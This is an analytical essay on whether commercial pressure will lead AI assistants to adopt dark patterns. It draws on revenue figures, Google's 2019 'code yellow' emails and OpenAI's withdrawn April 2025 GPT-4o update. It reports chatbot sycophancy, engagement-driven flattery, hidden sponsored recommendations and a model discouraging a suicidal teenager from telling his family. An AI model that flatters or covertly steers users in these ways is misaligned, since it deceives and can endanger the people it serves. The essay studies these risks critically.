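# Will AI assistants inevitably adopt dark patterns once they must earn revenue?

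## How the need for revenue could lead to manipulative design

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Each reply costs the provider money because it runs on computers the provider owns or rents, but most users pay nothing. In December 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report. Investors have covered much of the gap between costs and revenue, and they want a return.

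Social networks, search engines and online shops began by attracting users and later looked for ways to earn more from them, often at the users' expense. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this decline "enshittification". Many people expect AI assistants to follow the same path. Their expectation rests on several separate claims about costs, design and user behaviour, some of which are much stronger than others.

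### What counts as a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that lead people to do things they did not mean to do. Here the term means a design that gets users to do something that serves the provider and that they would not choose if they understood it. Standard examples are a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end, and a pre-ticked box that signs the customer up for something extra. The first works through inertia and the second through people's tendency to stay with a default. The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), a survey for consumer regulators, covers both types and found that mild-looking tricks of this sort may work at least as well as aggressive ones such as nagging.

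A chatbot can manipulate users through the wording of its replies. When a user says it is time for bed, the chatbot might plead with them to stay a little longer because the evening will be lonely otherwise. Or when a user asks which running shoes suit flat feet, it might name a shoe whose maker paid for the mention, without disclosing the payment. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the older definition of dark patterns to cover manipulative or deceptive strategies in dialogue that steer users towards beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt. Some interface tricks have no counterpart in conversation. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative chatbot replies, leaves out hidden subscription costs because they belong to billing. An assistant's provider can still use both kinds, because the assistant comes with a billing page too.

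Neither the OECD nor Shi and colleagues require intent for a design to count as a dark pattern. Online companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show random groups of users different versions of a page and keep the version that scores best. A designer can adopt a dark pattern this way without asking why it scored best. Training can introduce one into a chatbot without a designer choosing it. Developers score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, including flattery if it scores well.

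Much commercial influence falls outside the definition. When an advertisement next to an answer is labelled, users can see who it comes from and discount it. An assistant that openly argues for the annual plan over the monthly one is persuading users. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz, whom the OECD cites, distinguish marketing, which tries to change what people want, from dark patterns, most of which get people to act against what they already want. The distinction is not always clear, since a price of $4.99 exploits a quirk of perception and almost nobody objects to it. Luguri and Strahilevitz also suggest treating a practice as suspect if it more than doubles the uptake that a neutral interface would get, but it is hard to say what a neutral conversation would be.

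Dark patterns are harder to distinguish from honest mistakes if the definition doesn't require intent. A chatbot that recommends a discontinued shoe because its data are out of date misleads the user, but nobody profits. Unlike mistakes, which have no consistent direction, dark patterns probably tend to favour the provider's income. The provider keeps them because its metrics look good. A single bad reply will rarely show which of the two it was. Telling them apart takes many replies, preferably compared with replies in which the provider had no money at stake.

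### How a hosted assistant earns money, and what it pays for

OpenAI draws on nearly every available source of income. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, lists subscriptions for individuals and teams, usage fees for developers who build on its models, and a free tier supported by advertising and commerce. In commerce, a provider can take a commission when a user buys something through the chatbot. Anthropic relies far more on a single source. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use.

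According to the same prospectus, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in those six months and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers (inference) and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. Serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, and computing for future models took about 60. OpenAI's position in 2025 was tighter. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $13 billion against spending of $34 billion. Friar's figure of more than $20 billion for 2025 does not contradict this, because it is an annualized run rate, which scales up recent revenue to twelve months. At Anthropic, at least, the urgent need for revenue comes less from the cost of serving customers today than from the cost of developing the next model and from contracts for computing power that the company signed years ahead.

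How a provider earns determines whether it gains or loses when a user sends one more message.

| Source of income | Effect of one more message on profit | Manipulation that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Lowers it by the inference cost | Obstructed cancellation, quiet renewal, a weaker model at the same price |
| Advertising | Raises it if the advertisement earns more than the reply costs | Prolonged conversations, disguised advertisements |
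| Usage fees | Raises it, and longer output raises it further | Padded answers, needless extra steps |
| Commission | Lowers it unless a purchase follows | Steering towards whichever seller pays most |

Under a flat fee, a subscriber who never opens the app costs the provider the least but is also likely to cancel, so the provider wants users to form a habit without sending too many messages. Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. When a subscriber pays a flat fee, that growth raises the provider's costs, but it presumably also gives the subscriber a reason to renew. Subscriptions therefore weaken the motive to prolong conversations, but providers still have a motive to make users fond of the product, and flattery can help them do that.

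Usage fees reward padded output more directly than any other revenue model, but the customer also gets a bill for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies realizing how much they spend on Claude, and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain in which 40% put their savings from AI below 10%. A finance department that reads its invoices will eventually notice wasted output, whereas someone who enjoys an evening's chat on a free plan gets no invoice for the time.

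### The argument for inevitability

Two essays from November 2025 make the pessimistic case. Rock, in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, argues from what happened to Amazon and Google search, and the Center for Humane Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, argues from how developers train models. In steps, the combined argument runs roughly like this:

1. Providers need revenue that keeps growing, because research and computing contracts cost more than their present income comfortably covers.
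2. Some manipulative designs earn more than the honest alternatives.
3. Providers will arrive at those designs whether or not anyone goes looking for them, since A/B tests and training both favour whatever raises the measured number.
4. Too few users notice and leave to make the designs unprofitable.
5. A provider that holds back earns less than its rivals and falls behind.
6. Neither the law nor a company's own commitments will prevent any of this.
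7. So assistants will adopt dark patterns.

The spending figures make premise 1 hard to dispute. Evidence from older services gives premise 2 decent support. The OECD describes a 2015 experiment by an American ticket reseller, in which customers spent over 20% more when the company hid mandatory fees until the end of the purchase. The company went back to hiding them. Rock and fellow researchers found that the sponsored results people click most on Amazon are often 17% more expensive than the unsponsored ones and a third less relevant. But Rock also points to Amazon's shopping chatbot, which initial evidence suggests brought in $10 billion of extra sales by helping people find what they wanted. Companies have a financial reason to manipulate users only when it earns more than helping them, and it will not always earn more.

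Good intentions do less to address Premise 3 than any other premise. The Center for Humane Technology argues that if developers reward a model for advertising revenue, it can learn forms of influence that no engineer designed. The group offers no experiment to support this prediction, but the prediction relies on the ordinary way models learn. To avoid this result, a provider has to measure something besides revenue and give that measure real weight.

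I think the argument depends most on premises 4 and 5, which are linked. A committee on digital platforms at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, which the OECD cites, concluded that honest companies may struggle where consumers cannot detect dark patterns or have grown used to them. If consumers do detect them, honesty becomes a selling point and premise 5 reverses. The OECD also records the opposite view, that companies eventually lose whatever they first gain from dark patterns, and notes that many successful online businesses don't use them.

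### Switching, hosting costs and quarterly growth

People on both sides of this dispute often cite the same three economic facts with confidence, but each fact can support either position.

If users can switch AI assistants in a few minutes, providers should have less reason to manipulate them, because anyone who notices can leave. Leaving is even easier for users who already work with several assistants, which economists call multi-homing. But easy switching protects only users who notice the manipulation, and it can also strengthen the motive to manipulate. A customer who may leave next month for an unrelated reason is worth less to keep, so the provider has more reason to earn what it can now. It also has a motive to make leaving harder, for instance by storing a user's history where rivals cannot read it. Anthropic's business customers illustrate the pressure. Kahn writes that many can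 cut their usage or terminate at little or no notice, while the company has committed itself to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, much of it payable whatever the demand. Anthropic has responded by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals, which is an open bargain rather than a dark pattern, but a less scrupulous provider could respond to the same mismatch with manipulative design.

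Falling hosting costs reduce how much revenue a provider needs from each user and make it easier for rivals to enter the market, but they can also make it profitable to prolong conversations that carry advertising. OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20% with better software, according to Friar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply costs one cent and the advertisement beside it earns 0.8 cents. The provider loses money on every additional message, so it has no reason to prolong the conversation. If the cost falls to half a cent, every additional message makes a profit of 0.3 cents, which gives the provider a reason to keep people talking.

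*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of a single provider that sells both subscriptions and advertising. When computing gets cheaper, the provider improves its service and shows some users fewer advertisements, because interruptions spoil a better product more. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, because better answers make the remaining advertisements more valuable. Advertising in the model also pays for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, so a growing advertising business is not in itself evidence of manipulation. Lower costs will not necessarily relieve the pressure for revenue, because providers spend so much of their income on research.

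Pessimists rely most on the pressure for quarterly growth. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo on 3 December 2026 that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure ahead of a stock market listing in 2027. The phrase means expected future revenue, converted to its value today. Read literally, this measure rewards long-term thinking, because it falls now if a subscriber is expected to leave in disgust next year. Yet Brockman also wrote that most projects should aim at horizons such as six months, because two years is an extremely long time in AI. He added that staff should resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission (凤凰网 carries these passages). The memo reduces weekly users to a proxy for revenue, which gives staff less reason to increase use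 for its own sake and more reason to earn money from existing use.

How patient a listed company can be depends partly on who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' returns against other interests and a stated public purpose, and gives its founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Founders with that much control can ignore a bad quarter, but they still have to pay for computing.

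### When a manipulative design pays

A simple inequality shows how these considerations combine. Let g be the extra profit that a manipulative design brings in per user per month. Let q be the share of users who notice it in a given month, s the share of those who then leave, and V the profit that the provider loses with each departure. The design pays if

g > q × s × V

The left side is the gain and the right side is the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the design adds $0.50 per user per month, half of those who notice it leave, and the provider normally earns a margin of $5 per user per month. A provider that looks twelve months ahead sets V at $60. The expected loss is then q × 0.5 × $60, or $30 times q, so the design is profitable if q is below about 1.7%, or one user in sixty. A provider that looks only three months ahead sets V at $15, which raises the threshold to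 about 6.7%, or one user in fifteen. The shorter horizon alone lets the provider profit from a design that four times as many users notice.

Since V is the monthly margin multiplied by the number of months, the condition can also be written as q < (g ÷ margin) ÷ (s × months). In the example, the design raises the margin by a tenth, and 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 12) gives the same 1.7%. The threshold depends on the proportional gain in margin, not the user's dollar value, so a free user worth 50 cents a month is as tempting a target as a subscriber worth $5 if manipulation adds a tenth in both cases. The formula also shows why low switching costs have an ambiguous effect. Suppose that easier switching doubles s, so that everyone who notices leaves, but also halves the time a customer would otherwise have stayed, from twelve months to six. The two effects cancel, and the threshold stays at 1.7%.

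The available evidence on q and s for assistants is indirect. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants eleven conversational scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. The participants readily spotted commercial agendas, intrusions on privacy and fake authority, but they often missed flattery and long-windedness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Users at home have no neutral reply for comparison, so they may well notice less. Users who do notice manipulation may also stay. Some participants accepted or even preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users during a conversation, cites earlier work in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them. These findings suggest that q × s is low for the softer kinds of manipulation, but they come from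 studies of recognition and response, so they are weak evidence of how many customers a company would lose in a month.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains the published model closest to the inequality. In it, a provider decides for each query whether to put an advertisement in its reply to a non-paying user. Every reply costs money to generate, but only replies with advertisements bring in money immediately. Replies without them add to the user's good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The provider does best by showing an advertisement only when the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out, and a more patient provider shows fewer. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, advertising in every reply earned more early on but drove users away and slowed the growth of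 subscriptions. Switching later to replies without advertisements did not recover what the provider had lost.

That result supports the view that self-interest will keep providers honest, but it applies only partly to dark patterns. Users in the model respond to advertisements because they see them. They may never notice a hidden sponsorship or a flattering tone, and then much of the penalty disappears, which is why the inequality needs q as a separate term.

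The inequality is crude and can both overstate and understate the profit from manipulation. It can overstate the profit because it assumes that each user notices manipulation independently, when one journalist who publishes a screenshot can raise q for everyone at once. It also omits fines and the loss of users who never identify the manipulation but find the assistant less useful and drift away. It can understate the profit because a chatbot can adapt its wording to each person. A design that is unprofitable on average could still be profitable if the provider, or an automated training process, applied it only to the users least likely to notice. The average q would then understate the incentive to manipulate, and the users harmed would be those least able to complain.

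### Three readings of "inevitably"

People who call dark patterns inevitable may mean that every provider will adopt them, that providers serving most of the market will, or that at least some providers will. These are very different predictions, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching from one to another.

The strongest claim, that every provider will adopt dark patterns, requires all six premises to hold for each company, including those with unusual owners, wealthy business customers or a reputation to protect. One lasting exception would refute it. For the claim that at least some providers will adopt them, one company with a short time horizon and inattentive users is enough. Premise 5 hardly matters here, because a company can adopt dark patterns even if those that refuse don't fall behind. Dark patterns are so common elsewhere online that it would be strange if no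 chatbot had any. The OECD cites a study that found at least one in 95% of 240 popular apps.

The claim about most of the market is the most useful one to debate because it describes what an ordinary user would encounter. It should be about users rather than companies, since ten honest small providers do little for the public if the one with a billion users is manipulative. It also needs a time limit, such as most users facing dark patterns within three years of a provider's stock market listing. Without a limit, the prediction could never be proven wrong, however many years passed without manipulation.

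## Google Search: a free service under pressure for advertising growth

Critics of AI assistants cite Google more often than any other precedent. Its search engine was free and popular before it earned much, and its founders had warned about advertising. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were at Stanford in 1998 when they described a prototype covering at least 24 million web pages in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix on advertising and "mixed motives", they predicted that search engines funded by advertisers would favour advertisers over users. When they searched for "cellular phone", the prototype's top result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine with phone companies as paying customers could justify showing it. They also worried about subtler bias, such as a small boost for friendly companies, because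 it would be very hard to detect.

Google began selling advertisements two years later. In *For What It's Worth*, a post on his blog about search, Battelle (2007) reprinted the appendix and remarked on how many ads Google had added to its results.

### How Google marked its ads

Google's main safeguard was to keep ads separate from unpaid, or "organic", results. An auction chose the ads, a ranking system chose the organic results, and different teams ran the two. A tinted background used to set the ads at the top of the page apart from the results below, but Google later dropped it and relied on a small coloured label. According to Zitron's *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, an angry and widely read essay from April 2024, Google replaced the bright green label on phones with a small black one in May 2019 and left the ad's link looking like any other result. Google extended the change to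 desktop pages in January 2020.

Google never removed the ad label, so an attentive user could still recognise an ad. The redesign was a dark pattern only for people who clicked an ad because they mistook it for an ordinary result and would otherwise have chosen differently. It matters how many people did this, but we can't determine that from the look of the page. The changes all made ads harder to pick out, as would be expected if a company kept whichever design drew more clicks on ads, though a preference for tidier pages might also explain some of them.

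### The 2019 "code yellow"

Internal emails show the pressure behind such decisions much more directly. They became public in 2023 as exhibits in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about how the company protected its dominance in search.

In October 2018, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's advertising business, and Carlos Kirjner, who worked in finance, argued about the next year's revenue plan (*a few thoughts about tomorrow's meeting*, Raghavan and Kirjner, 2018). Kirjner thought the plan was conservative because the revenue team itself expected about $2 billion more. Raghavan called that idea "laughably off". He had met engineers and product managers who wanted to quit because they thought Google squeezed out revenue and only claimed to care about users. Some who were leaving told him that managers had held them to a "20% bar", presumably for annual growth, which the US Department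 of Justice put at over 20% in its closing slides. Raghavan thought the pressure had led them to accept effects on users that they would not have considered a couple of years earlier.

By February 2019 the demands had reached the search team. Ben Gomes, the head of search, and his senior colleagues Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur discussed how to respond in *Getting ridiculous* (2019). Finance wanted the team to raise its target by three to four million daily users on desktop computers in the United States and Germany. That was tiny compared with the headline target of 1.85 billion, but the sales quotas were based on having those users. Thakur refused to commit to the increase because he had no way to deliver a precise number of users. Separately, the company aimed to increase commercial searches, meaning searches by people who might buy something, by 2% in 2019.

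Thakur explained the problem with that goal by comparing search to a shopping mall. If shoppers find what they want quickly, they look at fewer products per visit but come back more often. Better search can therefore reduce queries in the short run and increase them later. Fox compared search to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team worked hard on price and felt that the search team was neglecting quantity. Fox thought search should stay as it was, and he observed that the ads team's methods had produced two and a half screens of ads on some mobile searches, along with strong revenue growth. The 2% figure was then removed from the company-wide goals because an executive feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. The search team still had to agree on a target with the ads team.

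On 5 February two advertising executives, Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an internal emergency that takes priority over other work. The message, passed on to Gomes in *search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), warned that search revenue would probably end the quarter significantly behind. Dischler blamed slow growth in queries, late launches of money-making features and weak spending in sectors such as finance and cars. He asked the teams for search and Chrome, Google's web browser, to investigate the shortfall in queries. The emergency would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the launches were on track.

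Gomes objected the next day that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help explain a loss of queries but not a loss of revenue, and he worried that everyone was thinking only about growth. According to Zitron, Raghavan credited "heroic RPM engineering" when the code yellow ended on 22 March. RPM is revenue per thousand searches, so the ads team had closed the gap by earning more from each search while the number of searches stayed weak.

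Gomes then drafted a reply listing ways to increase queries quickly that would hurt users. For instance, Google could turn off spelling correction so that people would have to search again. He wrote that he was "deeply deeply uncomfortable" with such methods and rejected queries as a measure of success for that reason. He testified in court that Google would never do these things, according to a Google statement reprinted by Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site. Nobody has shown that Google did any of them.

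The ads team was short again within weeks. *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019) is about a change the browser team had made to Chrome's address bar seven months earlier. The change was better for users but reduced the number of searches, and Dischler wanted Chrome to consider undoing it. Otherwise, he wrote on 3 May, the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter running and Google would disappoint investors again. He also asked for "scrappy tactical tweaks", such as more space around the search box on new tabs.

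Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, proposed instead that his team improve the suggestions in the address bar, which increased searches without making the browser worse. He pointed out that users in a trial of the older design had noticed it and reported it on Reddit as a bug. The exchange ends without a decision on the rollback. But Sabharwal conceded that if his team had known then what it knew now, it would probably have held the original improvement back until other changes could make up for the lost searches. Users who never saw an improvement can't complain that it is missing, as they can when a company removes a feature, so q, the share who notice in the earlier inequality, is zero.

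Dischler also said that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout, due by the end of May, which would be "very revenue positive". The black ad labels reached phones that same month. He did not describe the layout, so it may have been something else, but if it was the same redesign, a quarterly shortfall led Google to speed up a change that made ads harder to recognise.

### Zitron's account and Google's reply

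Zitron blames Raghavan, calling him the "mastermind" of the code yellow and saying he pushed Gomes out and ruined search. Gomes testified that he led search from 2018 to 2020 and that Raghavan succeeded him (The Capitol Forum, *103123 USA v Google PM*, 2023), but the published emails don't explain why he was replaced. Raghavan's own complaint of October 2018 also weakens Zitron's account. He understood what the targets were doing to users, yet five months later he was demanding "drastic steps" on queries. He seems to have been driven less by bad character than by a target that anyone running advertising would have had to meet.

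Zitron also suggests, while saying it is a guess, that Google responded to the code yellow by reversing earlier improvements to its ranking. A large ranking update in March 2019 brought traffic back to sites that earlier updates had pushed down. Google called the claim "baseless speculation" and said it had designed the update to improve results. Zitron's *In Response To Google* cites an analysis by the software company Sistrix, which found that 75% of the sites that gained from the update had lost ground in 2018. The analysis shows that the update undid some earlier effects, but not that revenue was the reason. A search journalist Zitron quotes thought a true rollback was highly unlikely.

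Google responded more broadly that its ads systems do not affect organic results. Dischler likewise testified that the organic team does not use data from the ads team in its ranking. None of these emails contradicts him, but they show that revenue targets influenced what the search and browser teams worked on, when they launched it and whether they might have to undo it. Revenue targets could have this influence even if Google kept all advertising data out of its ranking system.

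### Power over users and advertisers

On 5 August 2024 the judge in the case, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with it. Much of the *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) concerns the billions of dollars Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. Its agreements with these companies denied rivals the queries they needed to improve.

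A 2020 Google study found that the company would not lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its search engine. SGI Europe, a trade publication, quotes the judge's reasoning that the ability to worsen a product without losing customers is evidence of monopoly power, just as the ability to raise prices is. *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, adds that Google admitted making product changes without worrying that users might leave. These findings concern Google's ability to make search worse without losing business and do not establish that it did so.

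The court went further on advertisers, finding that Google had raised the price of text ads through small, rarely announced changes to its auctions, without fear of losing business, in a passage that Skift (2024) quotes. The US Department of Justice's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, reproduce findings that those prices were well above the competitive level and that the product had got worse. Advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue* reports Google's defence that an auction sets the price and nobody pays more than their maximum bid. That is true, but a company that writes the auction's rules can still push prices closer to those maximums.

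Google announced that it would appeal, and it welcomed the judge's description of its search engine as the industry's best. The US District Court for the District of Columbia issued its remedies decision in September 2025.

### Doctorow's theory, tested on search

In Cory Doctorow's theory of enshittification, a company first treats users well to attract them. Once they are unlikely to leave, it shifts value from them to business customers, such as advertisers. When those businesses also depend on it, the company takes the value back from both groups for its shareholders. Doctorow doesn't think this happens automatically. He argues that companies hold back while they fear competitors, regulators, users with tools such as ad blockers, or employees who refuse to do the work, and that the decline sets in as those constraints weaken. People who use his word for a decline that every platform must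 go through, as the Center for Humane Technology does, leave out the conditions his theory depends on.

*Suckage begins here* (Zeldman, 2024) quotes the publisher Tim O'Reilly's proposed trigger for the change. O'Reilly argues that a dominant company can profit from new users while its market is growing, but when growth slows, it tries to keep its profits up by extracting more from existing users. The code yellow fits this explanation well, since it began when queries fell behind forecast. Thakur thought finance was having to learn how the business worked because "the free ride is ending".

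Doctorow (2024), in *The specific process by which Google enshittified its search*, sides with Zitron about Raghavan. The trial evidence supports Doctorow's last stage better than his account of users. The court found that advertisers paid more for a worse product. For users, there is evidence of the fainter labels, the screens full of ads and the arguments over Chrome, but no comparable finding that organic results declined. Human raters who compared results without branding scored Google above Microsoft's Bing throughout Gomes's time in charge, though Google could have got worse and still beaten Bing.

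Employees were a constraint in 2019. Gomes, Thakur and Sabharwal all resisted, and spelling correction stayed on. But they had no formal power to refuse a target, and the protection lasted only as long as people like them held those jobs.

The theory has most trouble with lock-in. Google's users could always switch to Bing or DuckDuckGo and lose almost nothing, whereas people who leave Facebook lose contact with friends. If a service could decay only when it was hard to leave, Google should have had little room to let search get worse, but its own study found that it had plenty.

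Google and the court explain this differently. In *Key takeaways from the Search trial*, Google argues that it won by investing, and notes that its search engineering team was five times the size of Bing's in 2018. The court gave much more weight to the paid defaults. Both explanations can be true. Users have to make a deliberate decision to leave a default, and they gain little by leaving for a weak rival. Either factor keeps down s, the share of users who leave among those who notice that the page has got worse. Decay here therefore required users to have only weak reasons to leave, but it did not require lock-in. A company with a large lead in quality can let its product get somewhat worse before the second-best product becomes attractive.

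### What carries over to assistants

Investors expected a certain revenue from Google, sales quotas were based on that expectation, and the quotas led to requests to the people who built the product. This sequence is the most transferable part of the story, because it can recur at any provider that sells advertising, including one that promises, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, that ads will not influence answers. Such a promise covers the equivalent of Google's ranking system, but not decisions about which improvements to release or how often to prompt users to continue.

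Subscriptions distinguish AI assistants from Google Search. Google's searchers paid nothing, so the company could lose only future ad clicks when they were dissatisfied. An assistant's subscribers can cancel, which directly reduces the provider's income, and the provider can see how many do. People on free plans don't have that leverage, and they are the most likely to see advertising.

The cost of each reply matters too. Google's ads team could welcome almost any extra commercial search because it earned far more than it cost. A company whose assistant made users ask everything twice, as Google's users would have had to without spelling correction, would also pay for the second reply. The temptation to prompt extra questions is therefore likely to be strongest on free plans, in conversations about shopping, travel or insurance, where an ad is most likely to cover that cost.

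Bias toward advertisers is harder to detect in an assistant's answer than on a search results page. A results page shows ads next to unpaid alternatives, and even a faint label lets users compare them. Outsiders can photograph the page, count the ads and track how the labels change over the years. An assistant usually gives one answer, worded for one person. The Center for Humane Technology imagines a job-seeker who asks how to impress at an interview and gets advice that starts with clothes, perhaps because fashion retailers pay more than career counsellors. She has no second list to compare it with, such as one that starts with rehearsing her answers. Brin and Page's worry that a search engine could give friendly companies a small, undetectable boost applies more strongly to her than to Google's users in 1998.

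## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: tuning for return visits

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. Unlike Google, which earned more from extra searches, OpenAI earned nothing more when somebody sent ChatGPT another message. But it wanted people to like the replies and come back, because it needed a growing audience to sell subscriptions and justify its valuation.

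The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had a fault that researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

### How user feedback enters training

A developer first trains a model to predict text, which enables it to continue a document but does not yet make it much use in conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account of the episode, describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the training system scores the model's own replies with reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that score highly.

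OpenAI combines several signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose, with invented scores, that a user submits a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest critique 0.8 and a gushing reply 0.6, while a signal built from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the critique scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The gushing reply comes out ahead whenever users' ratings count for more than a third, even though nobody has added a reward for flattery or changed the main signal.

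After training, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checks for dangerous behaviour, and asks experienced staff to talk with the model, which it calls a "vibe check". It then gives the model to a small group of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies and their patterns of use. User feedback is therefore used in both training and the A/B test. If people tend to rate flattery highly, training makes the model more flattering, and the A/B test is unlikely to reveal the problem because the users in it tend to rate flattery highly too.

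### OpenAI's account of the release

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called these findings an early assessment.

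OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, whereas the later post calls them an addition. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps the ratings had guided earlier models less directly.

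The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the good test results and chose to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

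The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make ChatGPT more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

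Goldman (2025) compares the old and new instructions, as published by a user known as Pliny. The old ones told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new ones told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, doubted that the change fixed the underlying problem. He warned that trying to stop a model from flattering users may only teach it to avoid flattery they will notice.

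### The version called HH

OpenAI's account leaves out the number that makes this case relevant to revenue. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

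Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues asked why this mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four unnamed employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then assessed HH. An unnamed member said the team thought it seemed off because its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three unnamed employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to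 discuss sycophancy.

That last detail is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. They could both be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review. But a dedicated channel on the problem would have been a much clearer warning than a feeling that something was off. OpenAI could also have measured the problem, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

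The four employees are the only sources for the claim that HH raised return visits, and neither they nor OpenAI has published a figure. The claim is plausible because OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests compare. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further, saying that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that users' ratings influenced the training and return rates helped managers choose between finished versions. Nobody has shown that return rates were a reward signal.

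Training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, so it can exploit a flawed measure far more thoroughly than managers can by choosing the best of five or six candidates. Still, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each chosen version became the starting point for the next round, modest preferences for more agreeable versions could have added up.

### The flattering version that OpenAI kept

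When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

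The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with the chatbot about suicide since March and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. In other cases, it told an accountant that he lived in a simulated reality and told a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

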